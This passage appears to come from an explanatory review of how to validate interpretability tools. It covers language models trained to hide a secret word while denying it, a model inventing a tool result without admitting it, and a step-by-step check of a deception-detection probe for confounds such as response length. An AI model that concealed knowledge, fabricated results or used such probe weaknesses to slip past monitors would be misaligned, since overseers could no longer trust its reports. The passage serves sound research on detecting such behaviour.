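The chip differs from a brain in many ways, and Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from one to the other. They concede that experiments which isolated a single operation would have made the damage easier to interpret. But they argue that neuroscientists should worry about methods that can't explain even a simple processor.

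Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers artificial networks as a testing ground because they share more with the brain. Researchers can observe every unit, so they can't blame a failed explanation on a region they didn't record. Lindsay also sees an advantage in not knowing how a trained network works. Someone who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing, and testing on simple systems favours methods that find simple mechanisms. Lindsay proposes that researchers use a tool to form a hypothesis about the network, then test it with a new experiment. The spider-to-ant swaps with the Jacobian lens followed this pattern.

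### Secrets planted in a language model

Researchers can also train a secret into a language model, which gives them a known answer inside a system that is otherwise poorly understood. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used models trained to give hints about one of 20 words without writing it. An activation oracle, a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations, then had to name the word. The oracle never received the text, so without the activations it could only guess, with a 5% chance of being right.

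The table gives results for four oracles, each tested on 6,000 samples. The AUROC columns show how well two confidence measures distinguish correct from incorrect free-text answers.

| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from the 20 words | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of agreement among 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
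| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The oracles clearly extracted information from the activations, and more of it than their free-text answers showed. Most wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". Prompting an oracle for its confidence gave no useful information, and Gemma-2-9B answered "100" almost every time. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked much better.

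Someone looking for an unknown goal in a real model would probably do worse, because they would have no list of 20 candidates. For three of the four oracles, Torrielli and colleagues also chose the layer that gave the highest accuracy on this task, which requires knowing the secret. In their layer comparison for Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% halfway through the target model and 41% three quarters of the way through.

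A readout should also beat simpler methods. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. In every setting, the most successful methods for uncovering the secret used only the model's text.

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues reported in 2026 that the kind of narrow training used to plant them leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations. Bazzani and Mossing provide more direct evidence that success on planted secrets may not transfer to other tasks. As they trained natural language autoencoders, recovery of secret words kept improving for most of the 500 steps, but scores for identifying the period of a book, or the technique a model had used to solve a maths problem, peaked early and then declined.

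The best way to use the autoencoder also differed between tests. Secret words were easiest to find at the start of the model's reply, so averaging activations over many tokens made them harder to recover. When Bazzani and Mossing studied cases where a tool was broken and the model invented a result without admitting it, averaging helped until the window grew longer than the invented passage, though scores on this test varied a lot between training runs. Planted secrets can therefore show that a readout doesn't work at all, but they can rank two versions of it in the wrong order. A developer who tuned a readout only on secret words would train it for too long and average over too few tokens to catch invented results.

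### Putting other data through the same analysis

Researchers can also use known answers to check their own study. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) begins with an experiment of four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in runs 1 and 2, and B comes first in runs 3 and 4. Suppose the brain responds only to the order, with a signal of 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second.

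| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a traditional test correctly finds no difference. A decoder that holds out run 1 trains on the other three, where A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3. It learns that A has the higher signal and gets both trials in run 1 wrong. The same thing happens in every run, so its accuracy is 0%.

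A traditional test of reaction times will also find no difference if they depend only on trial order, so it won't reveal the cause. Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend running the same analysis on data other than the brain data, such as design variables (e.g. the trial's position), control data (e.g. reaction times), or simulated data with no effect. Here, replacing the brain signal with the trial's position (1 or 2) also gives 0% accuracy, so researchers can find the problem before scanning anyone. They can use the same approach to test a solution, such as holding out two runs with opposite orders, which brings accuracy to 50%.

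Their second example uses real scans of 17 people who pressed a button with the left or right finger. A decoder seemed to identify the finger from activity all over the brain, even within two seconds of the press, before the blood response could have shown it. The researchers ran the same analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers, and 33% gave a significant result instead of the expected 5%. Each run had 12 left presses and 3 right ones, and the analysis averaged the left and right presses separately. An average of 3 varies more than an average of 12, and even a linear decoder can exploit that difference. With equal numbers of presses, false positives fell to 5.4%, and the effects that remained at four to six seconds were in motor and sensory regions.

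This approach carries over to language models, where it is easier to use. Ni and Zou benefited from a similar check. In models that had adopted the majority's answer, their first readout ranked the model's original multiple-choice letter first only about 6% of the time, which could suggest that the models' internal answers had changed along with their output. But the same readout had also missed the model's own answer in the test described earlier, where the model was only following an instruction to report a letter. Ni and Zou concluded that the readout couldn't detect the original answer, so they looked for the underlying fact instead.

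### A deception probe, step by step

Suppose a researcher has 30 scenarios in which a model always lies and 30 in which it is always honest, with ten responses to each. The researcher averages the activations over each response, trains a linear probe at each of 40 layers, and tests each probe by cross-validation on randomly chosen responses. The probe at the best layer is 93% accurate.

The researcher first replaces the activations with the correct labels. The analysis reaches 100% accuracy, so the code hasn't scrambled the labels. Next, the researcher uses the identity of the scenario as the input, coded as 60 variables, each 1 for one scenario and 0 for the rest. Accuracy is again 100%, because responses to the same scenario appear in both the training and the test data. The original probe could therefore have succeeded by recognising scenarios, so the researcher then holds out one whole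 scenario at a time.

To check this change, the researcher gives the probe only the number 1 for every response, and accuracy drops to 0%. Holding out a scenario with lies leaves 29 scenarios with lies and 30 honest ones, so the probe predicts "honest" and is wrong about all ten held-out responses. Holding out one scenario of each kind together gives the expected 50%.

The researcher then replaces every token's activations with random numbers but keeps the real lengths of the responses. Over many simulations, the average accuracy is about 54%, because the researcher reports only the best of 40 layers. Real layers resemble one another, so the actual bias would be smaller. Choosing the layer using only the training scenarios removes the bias.

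The alarm threshold can also mislead when the scores are random numbers. If the lies are a quarter as long as the honest responses, their average scores have twice the standard deviation. A threshold that flags 1% of honest responses will then flag about 12% of lies, even though the scores are pure noise. This is the button-press error again, and AUROC would not detect it because both groups have the same average. Scoring the same number of tokens in every response fixes the problem.

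One control replaces the activations with the length of each response. If length alone gives 85% accuracy, the probe may be detecting how long the answer will be, and the researcher needs lies and honest answers of similar length. Another control uses the activations of a different model that only reads the finished responses. If a probe on that model is equally accurate, the original probe may be detecting features of the text rather than anything specific to the model that lied.

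Görgen and colleagues warn that their approach can't guarantee to find every problem. All of these tests take the labels as given, so none can show whether a response labelled as a lie really was one. They also cover only recorded variables. If every honest answer in these scenarios followed the model's instructions and every lie broke them, running the analysis on obedience would give 100% accuracy, but only if the researcher had thought to record obedience.
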